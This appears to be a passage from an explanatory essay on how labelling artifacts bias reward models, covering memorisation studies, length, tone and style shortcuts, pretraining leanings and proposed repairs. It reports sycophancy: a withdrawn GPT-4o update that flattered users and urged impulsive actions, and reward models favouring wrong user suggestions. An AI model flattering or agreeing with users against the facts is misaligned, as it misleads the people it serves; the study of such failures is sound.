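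The correction is imprecise. If the pool and the panel differ on 72 of the 300 pairs, 48 in one direction and 24 in the other, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the true gap could easily be anywhere from 2.5 to 13.5 points. A few hundred shared pairs are therefore enough to correct one common bias, but not many rare ones. The developer should also check that the gap is similar across topics, since people may rely more on a confident tone when they know little about the subject.

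The choice of panel matters even more. If the panel is made up of housing lawyers and the pool is the general public, the 8 points could reflect different values as well as more careful thought, and the correction would replace the public's values with the lawyers'. For questions of value, the developer should draw the panel at random from the pool, so that the main difference between the two groups is the procedure. For questions of fact, such as whether a letter states the law correctly, the panel should be made up of experts. In either case, the developer needs to follow up with people who drop out. If the 22 people who left the transplant study had different priorities from the 26 who stayed, no one could tell from the final weights.

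### A budget of 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labels and uses 500 of them to repeat earlier questions. If annotators agree with themselves 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.040,

or 4 percentage points. Agreement between 66% and 74% corresponds to an error rate between 22% and 15%.

This assumes that the repeats are independent, which is doubtful when one person supplies many of them. If a careless annotator answers 50 of the 500, she has a large effect on the average. Statisticians allow for such clustering by multiplying the variance by

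1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of repeats per annotator and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between annotators. The table assumes a ρ of 0.1, which means that annotators' long-run agreement rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

| Annotators | Repeats each | Equivalent independent repeats | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 357 | ±4.8 points |
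| 50 | 10 | 263 | ±5.5 points |
| 10 | 50 | 85 | ±9.8 points |

Spreading the repeats across many annotators gives the best estimate for the pool, but a developer can learn almost nothing about one person from five repeats. Even with 50 repeats, the margin of error for an individual is about 13 points. A developer who wants to judge individual annotators has to collect far more repeats, or save them for people whose other labels look suspicious.

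The repeats leave 9,500 labels for new pairs. Random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so losing 500 new pairs makes the standard errors only about 2.6% larger. This small increase is worth accepting because the repeats show how noisy the other labels are.

The panel takes more time. If one of its judgements takes as long as five ordinary labels, 300 judgements take as long as 1,500 labels. The developer now has 8,000 labels left for new pairs, which makes standard errors about 12% larger than with the full 10,000. At three minutes per ordinary label, the panel's work takes 75 hours, or three hours for each of 25 people.

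With 12 pairs per person and the same ρ, clustering also raises the standard error of the panel's 8-point gap from 2.8 to about 4 points, which makes the gap barely distinguishable from chance. Having fifty people judge six pairs each would lower the standard error to about 3.4 points for the same number of judgements, but the developer would have to train twice as many people.

### Which practices transfer

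The costs below are rough estimates for a programme of this size.

| Practice | What it corrects | Cost | Transfer to a large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank forms and balanced order | Anchors and position effects | Almost nothing | Unchanged |
| Delayed repeats | Undetected random error | About 5% of labels | Unchanged |
| Warnings about bias | Some self-generated anchors | Minutes per person | Unchanged, but weak against most of the hard biases |
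| Opposite wordings | Framing effects | A second version of the form | With changes: each version goes to a different random half |
| Training on the task | Misunderstood questions | Hours per person, again for each recruit | With changes: practice items replace the analyst |
| Two response modes | Bias specific to one mode | At least double per pair | With changes: only on a shared subset |
| Swing weighting | Range insensitivity | About an hour per person | With changes: the panel sets weights for everyone |
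| Interviews about conflicts | Contradictory answers | About 15 minutes per conflict | Not at all: panel only |
| Facilitated discussion and revision | Overlooked considerations | Several meetings | Not at all: panel only |
| A personal stake in the decision | Lack of care | No reliable price | Not at all: recruiting affected people comes closest |

A programme that can't afford a panel should still adopt the blank forms, balanced orders and repeats. It should also save the order, the wording and an anonymous annotator number with every label, because nobody can reconstruct these details after the contract ends.

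## How labelling artifacts enter a reward model

Even a developer who saves all these details can end up with a reward model that scores long letters to the tenant too highly. The obvious suspect is a labelling artifact, a pattern in the labels that comes from how the developer collected them and not from what people value. But the excess credit for length could have any of four sources:

| Source | How it could favour long letters | What could reduce it |
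|---|---|---|
| Question procedure | The screen usually shows the longer letter first | Balance the order |
| Annotators' shortcuts | Annotators take length as a sign of thoroughness | Ask whether the letter gives the right deadline |
| Sampling of responses and people | The long letters in the dataset came from a better AI model | Add good short letters and poor long ones |
| Pretrained model | The network already linked long, formal letters with good writing before training on any label | Start from another model, or collect many more labels |

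Better elicitation questions can change only how a person answers about a given pair, so they can correct artifacts from the procedure and from annotators' shortcuts, but not from the sampling. If the long letters really are better, annotators who judge every pair with perfect care will still choose them. The dataset then gives the reward model no evidence that length and quality differ, because it never pairs a good short letter with a poor long one.

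A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which developers adjust to produce a score instead of text. Where the labels offer little guidance, the score depends on what the network learned in pretraining. This influence doesn't come from the labels, so it isn't strictly a labelling artifact, but it can look just like one in the finished reward model.

### Measuring what a reward model has memorised

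One way to find such patterns is to compare how reward models treat a pair they trained on with how they treat it when it was left out. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did this with a measure called counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = training score − held-out score.

The training score is the average probability assigned to the person's actual choice by reward models trained on the pair. The held-out score is the same average for reward models trained without the pair. Both scores use probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula.

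Suppose someone chose a short letter over a long one. Reward models trained on that label give the choice a probability of 0.90, and models trained without it give 0.35. Memorisation is the difference, 0.55, which means that the general pattern in the data favoured the long letter and the models trained on this label learned it as an exception. Memorisation alone can't distinguish a pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 from one with 0.40 and 0.38, because the difference is 0.02 in both cases, so the two probabilities also need separate analysis.

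Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on 25 subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. The researchers included or left out all of a person's labels together, so that no reward model could learn that person's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the rest.

PRISM supplied about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people. At the start of a conversation, each person scored up to four responses from a pool of 21 AI models, and the model with the highest score wrote all later responses. The other dataset, Community Alignment (Community), supplied 137,000 pairs from 770 English-speaking participants in India and the United States. They repeatedly picked the best of four responses, all written by the same AI model.

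The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the three measures from features of each pair, including the strength of the preference and differences in length and tone. They used SHAP, a standard method, to divide each prediction among the features. The first row of the table gives the share of variance that all the features together explained. The other rows give the average size of each feature group's contribution.

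| | PRISM: training score | PRISM: held-out score | PRISM: memorisation | Community: training score | Community: held-out score | Community: memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 56% | 52% | 39% | 63% | 38% | 33% |
| Preference margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| AI model that wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | same for all | same for all | same for all |
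| Person's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

As Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge, these contributions are associations and do not show what caused the reward models' scores. The features also leave most of the variation in memorisation unexplained, partly because an average of five held-out results per pair is noisy.

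The reward models had only 1 billion parameters. A scaled-down experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results on PRISM, but many current reward models are even larger. The researchers also trained the models for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs was best after the first. By the end of the third, it fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation, though the same features might still matter most.

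### Strong preferences

The preference margin measures how strongly people favoured the chosen response. In PRISM, it is the gap between the two scores a person gave. Pairs with a large margin had high training scores, but their held-out scores were hardly any higher than those of other pairs, except at the extremes. The reward models had thus learned to favour the winners of strong preferences in their training data, but not to recognise strong preferences in new pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the difficult ones.

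The training method partly explains this result. For PRISM, the researchers built the margin into the training formula, as Meta had done for Llama 2, which pushes the model toward a high training score on those pairs. (The paper's formula adds the margin where Llama 2's subtracts it, apparently by mistake.)

Community's training formula had no margin, yet the margin was the best predictor of training scores there too. In this dataset, the margin comes from how far different people agreed about the same responses, and disagreement limits the training score by itself. If six of ten people choose A and four choose B, the best a reward model can do is give A a probability of 0.6. The average probability of their actual choices is then

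0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

however long the training lasts. If all ten choose A, it can approach 1. Other people's labels for the same pair can also stay in the training data when one person's labels are held out. This may be why the margin predicts held-out scores better in Community than in PRISM.

The flat held-out scores in PRISM are more worrying, because a developer who collects preference strengths wants the reward model to predict them for new prompts. But some of PRISM's large margins may be noise that no reward model could predict, since people sometimes gave identical responses very different scores.

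### Length, then and now

In both datasets, length and complexity contributed more to the reward models' scores on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The models tended to score the longer, more complex response higher on held-out pairs, and they had to memorise the exceptions. The most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM were often ones where the person chose a very brief response, sometimes a single word. The models also scored compliance above refusal by default and had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal.

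Research in 2023 and 2024 made length the best-known shortcut in reward modelling. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises the main finding that winning responses in preference datasets tend to be longer than losing ones, so reward models can learn to treat length as quality. That doesn't make every preference for length an artifact. In a 2025 experiment also cited there, removing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. At least some of those annotators may have wanted the extra detail.

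*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separates length from content by using school mathematics problems, where the right answer stays right however long the explanation is. Each problem had a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (both averaged under 190 words), and a wordier version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the short version or the wordy one.

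All five reward models in the test failed to do so, but in different directions. One released in 2023 did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length but usually chose the correct solution when it was wordy, so it was rewarding length rather than mathematics. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect, so that a short wrong solution scores higher than a long correct one.

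The newer reward models penalise length only in some cases. On a broader benchmark, one of them still tended to give longer responses higher rewards, but the correlation between length and reward was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. This tendency may be reasonable if the longer responses were better. A developer therefore can't assume from the early studies that a new reward model is biased towards length.

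Reward models still give extra reward for a confident tone. The tested models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Tests like these use finished reward models, so they can't show whether a bias came from annotators, data curation or the pretrained model. A developer would have to look for the bias in the labels to trace it to annotators.

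### Which AI model wrote the response

Which AI model wrote a response was the strongest predictor of memorisation in PRISM. The reward models' input did not include that model's name, but the text often contains clues such as characteristic phrasing. Their scores on held-out pairs fell sharply when a usually unpopular model had written the chosen response, or a popular one the rejected response. The fall was much smaller when the reward models had trained on the pair. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associated each AI model's style with people's approval and memorised the exceptions.

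This shortcut can look like good judgement. Suppose one AI model's responses beat another's 80% of the time. A reward model that only recognises the usual winner's style will pick the better response in about 80% of these pairs. It will be wrong whenever the usual loser does better, and those are the cases where a developer most needs its score to depend on the response's content.

However, an AI model's identity may be a proxy for real quality. People and the reward models ranked the 21 AI models in much the same order by average score, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. If people like a model because it is accurate, a reward model that favours its responses may have learned to recognise accuracy. When an unpopular model wins, the label could also be a mistake, and the reward model's prediction would then be better than the label. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using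 PRISM, because every response combines style and quality.

Fein and colleagues found a related pattern in their own five reward models. They measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with nine others. The rewards from all five models correlated with this measure, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. These correlations are weak, and they too could partly reflect the quality of the responses.

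The shortcut is least useful in reinforcement learning, where all the responses to a prompt come from the model being trained. PRISM includes such pairs from later in its conversations, and the reward models had lower scores on them even after training on them. Community avoids the shortcut by sampling all its responses from one AI model. Rewording PRISM's question could not have had the same effect.

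### Who took part, and when

In Community, people's backgrounds were the second-strongest predictor of memorisation. Most of this effect came from people with a secondary school education or less. Their choices had much lower held-out scores, meaning that reward models trained on other people predicted those choices poorly.

These people made up about 14% of the sample. Nearly all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's makers added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between the group and everyone else in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, so they treat the recruitment wave as a dataset artifact that the reward models memorised.

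The data can't establish this because education and wave are almost the same variable here. The instructions, the recruitment agency or something else may have changed between the waves, but less-educated people may also want different things from an AI system. If they do, their low held-out scores would mean that the reward models had failed to learn a minority's preferences, and a developer who corrected the supposed artifact would be removing those preferences.

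The first wave included about 15 people with the same level of education, about 2% of the sample. If reward models predicted their choices as poorly, education would be the likelier explanation, but so small a group would be weak evidence. A better design would recruit people of every education level in each wave.

### Leanings that come before the labels

To see what the pretrained model contributes, researchers have to keep the labels the same and change the model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) began with ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama models. They gave each one a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and recorded how it ranked a list of possible answers. Across 54 versions of the question, including some about the worst thing ever, Llama-based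 reward models consistently ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

These reward models came from several developers and had different training data, which might have explained the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. They did this with two datasets that shared no pairs, and varied the number of pairs.

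With about 77,000 pairs from one dataset, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Training on 106,000 pairs from the other dataset largely removed it, but a reward model built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the Llama one after the same training. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's training method deliberately preserves more of the original language model, so the amounts of data aren't directly comparable.

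The difference was also present in the language models before any reward modelling. For each word, Christian and colleagues calculated

score = ½ × (p + q) × ln(p / q),

where p is the word's probability as an answer from a Llama model and q is its probability from a Gemma model. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.05, the score is 0.175 × ln(6), or about 0.31. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

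Because the two sets of reward models were trained on the same labels, annotators' preferences can't explain the difference between them. The experiment doesn't show which set is closer to those preferences, since nobody asked the annotators to rank the words. The labels probably included few questions like these, so the pretrained model may have less influence on subjects that the labels cover well. The experiment also used one-word answers, so it doesn't show how much the leaning affects a letter to a tenant, although an earlier study by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

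Pretraining may also be only part of the source. The researchers built their reward models on versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions. The original pretrained versions showed the same difference in word probabilities, so the difference began in pretraining, but the later training could have strengthened or weakened it.

Two developers can train reward models on the same carefully elicited labels and get models with different values. Collecting more labels can narrow the gap, but asking more careful questions about the same pairs won't necessarily do so.

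### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have together caused the sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal that had kept it in check.

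OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts more emphasis on feedback and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term reactions. Neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would show how much the signal contributed. OpenAI therefore showed that the model became more sycophantic after an update that included the signal, but not that users' approval was the main cause.

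The case still shows how several sources can combine. The procedure is faulty because a thumbs-up button doesn't specify what users should judge. Users may take the shortcut of approving a reply because it agrees with them. Those who click may not be a representative sample of users. The button also records their reaction before they have tried the advice. If the tenant gives a thumbs-up to a letter that tells her she is certain to win, the developer learns that she liked reading it but not whether she got her deposit back.

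OpenAI's checks had the same weakness as the signal. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well.

Some preference datasets do not reward agreement with the user. In PRISM and Community, measures of sycophancy contributed little to Verhoeven and colleagues' predictions. Held-out scores fell when only the chosen response had adopted the user's framing without question, so the reward models were not favouring such responses by default.

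Fein and colleagues found a bias towards agreement in all five reward models they tested. They took questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. One recent model agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions, but also with 58% of wrong ones.

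## Testing a reward model for artifacts and correcting them

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with labels held out of training. This held-out accuracy can't reveal an artifact if the same procedure produced the training and test labels, because the artifact is in both. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can score 80% just by favoring the longer response.

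A biased reward model can even outscore an unbiased one when the test labels share its bias. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs of letters to tenants. In 600 pairs, one letter is obviously better and annotators always choose it. In the other 400, the difference is subtle, and annotators choose the longer letter 80% of the time, whichever is better. The longer letter is better in half of those 400 pairs. One reward model picks the better letter in every pair. The other picks the better letter in the obvious pairs but the longer letter in the subtle ones.

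| Reward model | Agrees with the test labels | Picks the better letter |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the preference | 600 + 160 + 40 = 800 (80%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Learned the bias | 600 + 320 = 920 (92%) | 600 + 200 = 800 (80%) |

A developer who goes by held-out accuracy will keep the biased model.

Low accuracy is hard to interpret too. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs of responses, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of these pairs, the model scored the rejected response higher, although it had seen the labels in training. GPT-4 Turbo, also asked to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, could separate the two responses in only 27% of pairs. Among those, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ordered correctly both before and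 after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those the reward model had ordered wrongly both times. Either people had mislabelled many of the wrongly ordered pairs, or the two AI models shared a bias.

### Predicting the labels without the content

The easiest test for an artifact is to hide what annotators were supposed to judge and see whether a simple model can still predict their labels. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watched a video clip and chose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The scores below are weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy, on 1,625 pairs.

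| Information available to the predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Length of each description | 56.1 |
| Length, and which AI model wrote each description | 65.8 |
| The descriptions, read by a trained AI judge | 66.5 |
| The descriptions, video and audio, given to a trained AI judge | 66.8 |

A formula that used none of the descriptions' text did about as well as judges with 7 billion parameters. The judges weren't given the name of the AI model that wrote each description, but a simple text classifier identified the writer from its style 99.5% of the time. In the 552 pairs where the annotator preferred the writer with the lower usual win rate, the trained judges still chose the other writer 63% to 80% of the time. Even a good judge would disagree with some of these labels, because each pair had only one annotator and a selection of surprising labels will contain a large share of the mistaken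 ones.

The test shows that a judge can reach the usual score without checking a description against the video. It doesn't show that people ignored the videos. The writers' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and the most successful writer may have described emotions more accurately.

For chatbot responses, the equivalent is to hide the tenant's message and predict the winner from the two letters alone. Successful prediction is only a reason to investigate further, because a letter can win for a legitimate reason, such as clear writing, that is visible without the message. Even if the labels contain a pattern, a model trained on them may not use it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for such patterns in MNLI, a dataset for training models to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another. They found, for example, that the word "never" raised the odds of a "contradiction"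 label by a factor of 2.86. They also checked whether models trained on the data relied on ten suspicious features, and found that one model relied on nine and another on six.

### Editing one feature

A researcher can test whether a model uses a feature by changing that feature, keeping the meaning the same and comparing the scores. Ravuru and Srivastava had one AI model make the smallest edit that would remove the feature. A program then checked that the feature was gone, and a second AI model checked that the meaning hadn't changed. If either check failed, the first model tried again. They applied this step to text classifiers, but with preference data they only searched for suspicious patterns.

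Fein and colleagues used edits of this kind to test reward models, including in the test where several newer models chose correct mathematics solutions less often when the solutions were wordy. The prompt told the AI model rewriting the solutions to keep the answer, but a longer explanation can introduce more errors, and those errors could justify part of the drop.

Another of their edits changed the order of a question's answer choices. The accuracy of one leading reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, on school mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. On three other sets of questions, the gap was at most 3.1 points. A developer who tests for a bias on only one kind of prompt could therefore miss or overestimate it.

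Revel and colleagues compared a regression with an edit test. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each response for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the reward with the others held constant. Before training on Anthropic's data, the reward model scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. After training, it scored them 2.09 points higher. The estimated reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. An eloquent response may be better in ways that the other 18 features miss, so we can't tell from these figures whether the remaining 0.81 is an artifact.

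They then had a small AI model change the tone of about 1,600 pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positive tone had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to disagreeing with the human label rose by 13% when the winning response became less positive, and by 12% when the losing one became more positive. (The paper's text says "winning" both times, but its formula shows that the second figure is for the losing response.) These effects are small, so tone can explain little of the 26% disagreement.

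### Testing on labels from another procedure

A developer who trained a reward model on quick pairwise choices can have a careful panel label the same test pairs. In the earlier example, if the panel always recognised the better letter, the unbiased reward model would score 100% and the biased one 80%, reversing their ranking.

The reversal is more informative than a fall in one model's score. Noisier labels from the panel would lower both scores, but random errors that are equally likely on every pair can't change which model is ahead. The panel must label the same pairs as the original annotators, because new prompts might be harder. Even then, the reversal could reflect a difference between the two groups of people.

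### Randomly assigning annotators

The strongest test removes that difference by assigning people to procedures at random and training a separate reward model on each set of labels. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the vague form "Which response is better?" produces more credit for length than the rewritten form about the tenant's problem. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Recruit 240 annotators and divide them at random into 12 teams of 20. Six teams use the vague form and six use the rewritten one.
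2. Have every team label the same 5,000 pairs, with the order of responses balanced in the same way.
3. Train one reward model on each team's labels, starting from the same pretrained model with the same settings.
4. Score 500 new letters, each in a plain version and a version padded with 100 words that repeat what it already says.

The outcome measure is

length premium = average of (r(padded) − r(plain)) / standard deviation of rewards,

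where the standard deviation comes from a fixed set of other responses. Dividing by it matters because more consistent labels produce larger rewards. Without this step, a form that made annotators more consistent could appear to increase the bias.

Two reward models can differ even if they learn from identical labels, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. *Reward Bias Substitution* accounts for this by repeating each training run with four random starts. Repeating only the training would miss the variation that comes from who happened to join each group. With separate teams, the spread among the six models for each form includes both sources of variation.

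Suppose the average premium is 0.40 with the vague form and 0.15 with the rewritten one, and the standard deviation among teams is 0.12 for each form. The standard error of the difference is

0.12 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 0.07.

The difference of 0.25 is more than three times that, so it would show that the vague form creates an artifact. The responses and the pretrained model were the same for everyone, and chance differences between teams are unlikely to produce so large a gap. A difference of 0.05 would be inconclusive. Even a difference of zero would not show that the vague form is free of artifacts, since both forms might encourage the same bias.

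The experiment needs 60,000 labels, six times as many as the earlier example allowed, so it makes more sense for a research group or a large developer than for a single feedback programme. Some earlier studies used parts of this design. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and on choices, but the labels came from an AI judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit rewards to labels from people who had seen different questions, but those rewards were point values for a delivery van on a grid rather than a neural network's scores for text.

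### Adding responses from other prompts

Once a developer has found an artifact, one way to reduce it is to add training examples in which it doesn't predict the winner. The RRM method from 2024 (the letters stand for robust reward model) creates these examples without new labels. For each prompt, the software picks two other prompts at random and borrows the winning and losing responses to both. It then adds two kinds of comparison:

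- Each of the prompt's own two responses beats each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight comparisons.
- Any two borrowed responses tie, which gives six more.

The tenant's letter, for example, beats a long, well-formatted recipe for soup. If winning responses in the dataset tend to use bold type, the reward model learns to favour it from the original pairs. In the eight new comparisons, half the winning responses and half the losing ones were winners in the original pairs, so bold type is equally common in both groups. The model learns from the ties that bold type doesn't improve an irrelevant response.

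Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and added new examples that an ordinary reward model predicted badly, for a total of 2.4 million. Training on this larger set produced a more robust reward model and raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The researchers also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning responses. When they added the same phrase to some new responses at random, the ordinary reward model picked those responses more often than the robust one did.

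The method has two weaknesses. A reward model can get the eight new comparisons right by checking whether a response is on topic, and still favour the longer of two on-topic responses, because the original pairs still reward length. The ties also train the model to give no credit for any quality visible without the prompt, including clear writing.

### Giving less weight to labels that depend on style

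Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits to decide how much each label should count. Before training, software makes versions of each winning response with plainer formatting, less padding or fewer stock phrases, and leaves the losing response alone. During training, the current reward model scores these versions. The software then calculates

sensitivity = average change in the winner's lead + penalty × share of edits that make it lose

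weight = 1 − sensitivity, but never less than 0.1.

Suppose a letter leads by 0.5, and two edits change its lead to 0.1 and −0.1. The average change is 0.5, and half of the edits make the letter lose. With a penalty of 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the label gets a weight of 0.25. If the edits had left the lead at 0.5, the label would have kept its full weight.

The researchers trained two reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference and tested them on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard pairs, style tends to favour the wrong response. The method raised accuracy on those pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. Random guessing would score 50%, so the method mostly stopped style from misleading the smaller model but did not make it good at these pairs.

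When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. They explain that an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned any shortcuts, so its responses to the edits are little help in predicting which labels will cause trouble later. A developer therefore can't calculate the weights once and store them with the dataset.

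The formula can also give sound labels too little weight. If edits reduce a letter's lead from 6 to 5, the letter still leads by a wide margin, but its label gets the minimum weight of 0.1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may remove useful information, and that they didn't edit losing responses, which can also contain shortcuts.

### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Before producing a score, the network represents each response as a long list of numbers. The researchers average these lists for wordy correct solutions and for short ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction that represents wordiness. For each new response, they then remove whatever part of its list lies along that direction:

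corrected list = list − (list · direction) × direction.

Suppose the lists have only two numbers, the score is their sum, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A plain letter is (2, 1) and scores 3.0, and a padded version is (2.6, 1.8) and scores 4.4. The plain letter has 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along the direction, and removing them leaves (0.8, −0.6). The padded letter has 3 units, and removing them also leaves (0.8, −0.6), so both letters now score 0.2.

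The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct mathematics solution over a wrong one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution: before | After | Wordy correct solution: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
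| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The correction worked whether a model had favoured wordiness or penalised it, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, DeBERTa did no better than chance once the correction removed its preference for length, because it had never learned to judge the mathematics.

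The same technique failed for agreement with the user. In the reward model from the research institute AllenAI, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on a test of general knowledge from 50.0% to 36.2%. But it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions from 82.6% to 37.2% in cases where the model had been wrong. On school mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The direction for agreement evidently also encodes information the model needs. Fein and colleagues argue that a single direction can't correct a preference for particular AI models' writing styles either, because style is entangled with content.

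### When a repair moves the bias

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalizing length during reinforcement learning shortened a small language model's responses, as intended. But its responses also expressed more confidence, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty had neither side effect.

The paper proves that a tester can't use scores on a fixed set of responses to tell a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. This is because training leads the AI system to write responses unlike those in the test set. None of the 30 published repairs the paper surveys came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. A developer should therefore train an AI system against the repaired reward model, or use the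 reward model to pick the best of many responses, and then measure the confidence, flattery and accuracy of the resulting responses as well as their length.

### Deciding what to remove

None of these methods can determine whether a feature is an artifact. Fein and colleagues could treat the effect of length as an error because mathematics problems have right answers, but a letter to the tenant does not. Some tenants want 200 extra words about their rights, and a correction that removes all credit for length would remove their preference along with the bias.

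The edits in *DynaCF* involve the same judgement, because its rules treat formatting as superficial, but a tenant may need numbered steps to follow the advice. *RRM* avoids naming features, but it still assumes that anything independent of the prompt shouldn't affect the reward.

A developer can more easily defend the choice of which features to correct for by starting with those almost nobody values, such as repeated sentences or the position of a response on the screen. When extra length adds information, the developer should ask people whether they want it and record the answer as a value judgement, as with the wording of the question.

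### Relabelling instead

Removing a bias from a reward model can't recover a preference that the labels never recorded. In the 400 subtle pairs, annotators chose the longer letter 80% of the time regardless of which was better, so their labels contain no information about quality. If a repair removes all credit for length and the reward model can only guess on those pairs, it will get about 200 right, and its overall accuracy will be 80%, the same as before the repair. Yang and colleagues may have found a real case of this. When they trained a judge to separate content from length and the writer's identity, the content score alone predicted people's choices no better than chance, though the separation may also have removed some information about quality from that score.

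Relabelling is therefore the better choice when annotators misunderstood the question, couldn't judge the answer or relied on a shortcut because checking took too long. For the subtle pairs, the developer could use the rewritten form, give annotators more time or hire a housing lawyer. If every long letter came from a better AI model, relabelling the same pairs won't help, and the developer needs new ones. Correcting the reward model makes more sense when the labels contain the right information and the bias is easy to define, or when the bias came from the pretrained model.

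The developer doesn't have to relabel every pair. Pairs whose winner changes after a harmless edit are good candidates, so the developer could use the sensitivity score from *DynaCF* to choose which labels to check instead of which to discount. The developer should add some randomly chosen pairs, because a reward model can also be confidently wrong about pairs whose winner stays the same after every edit.
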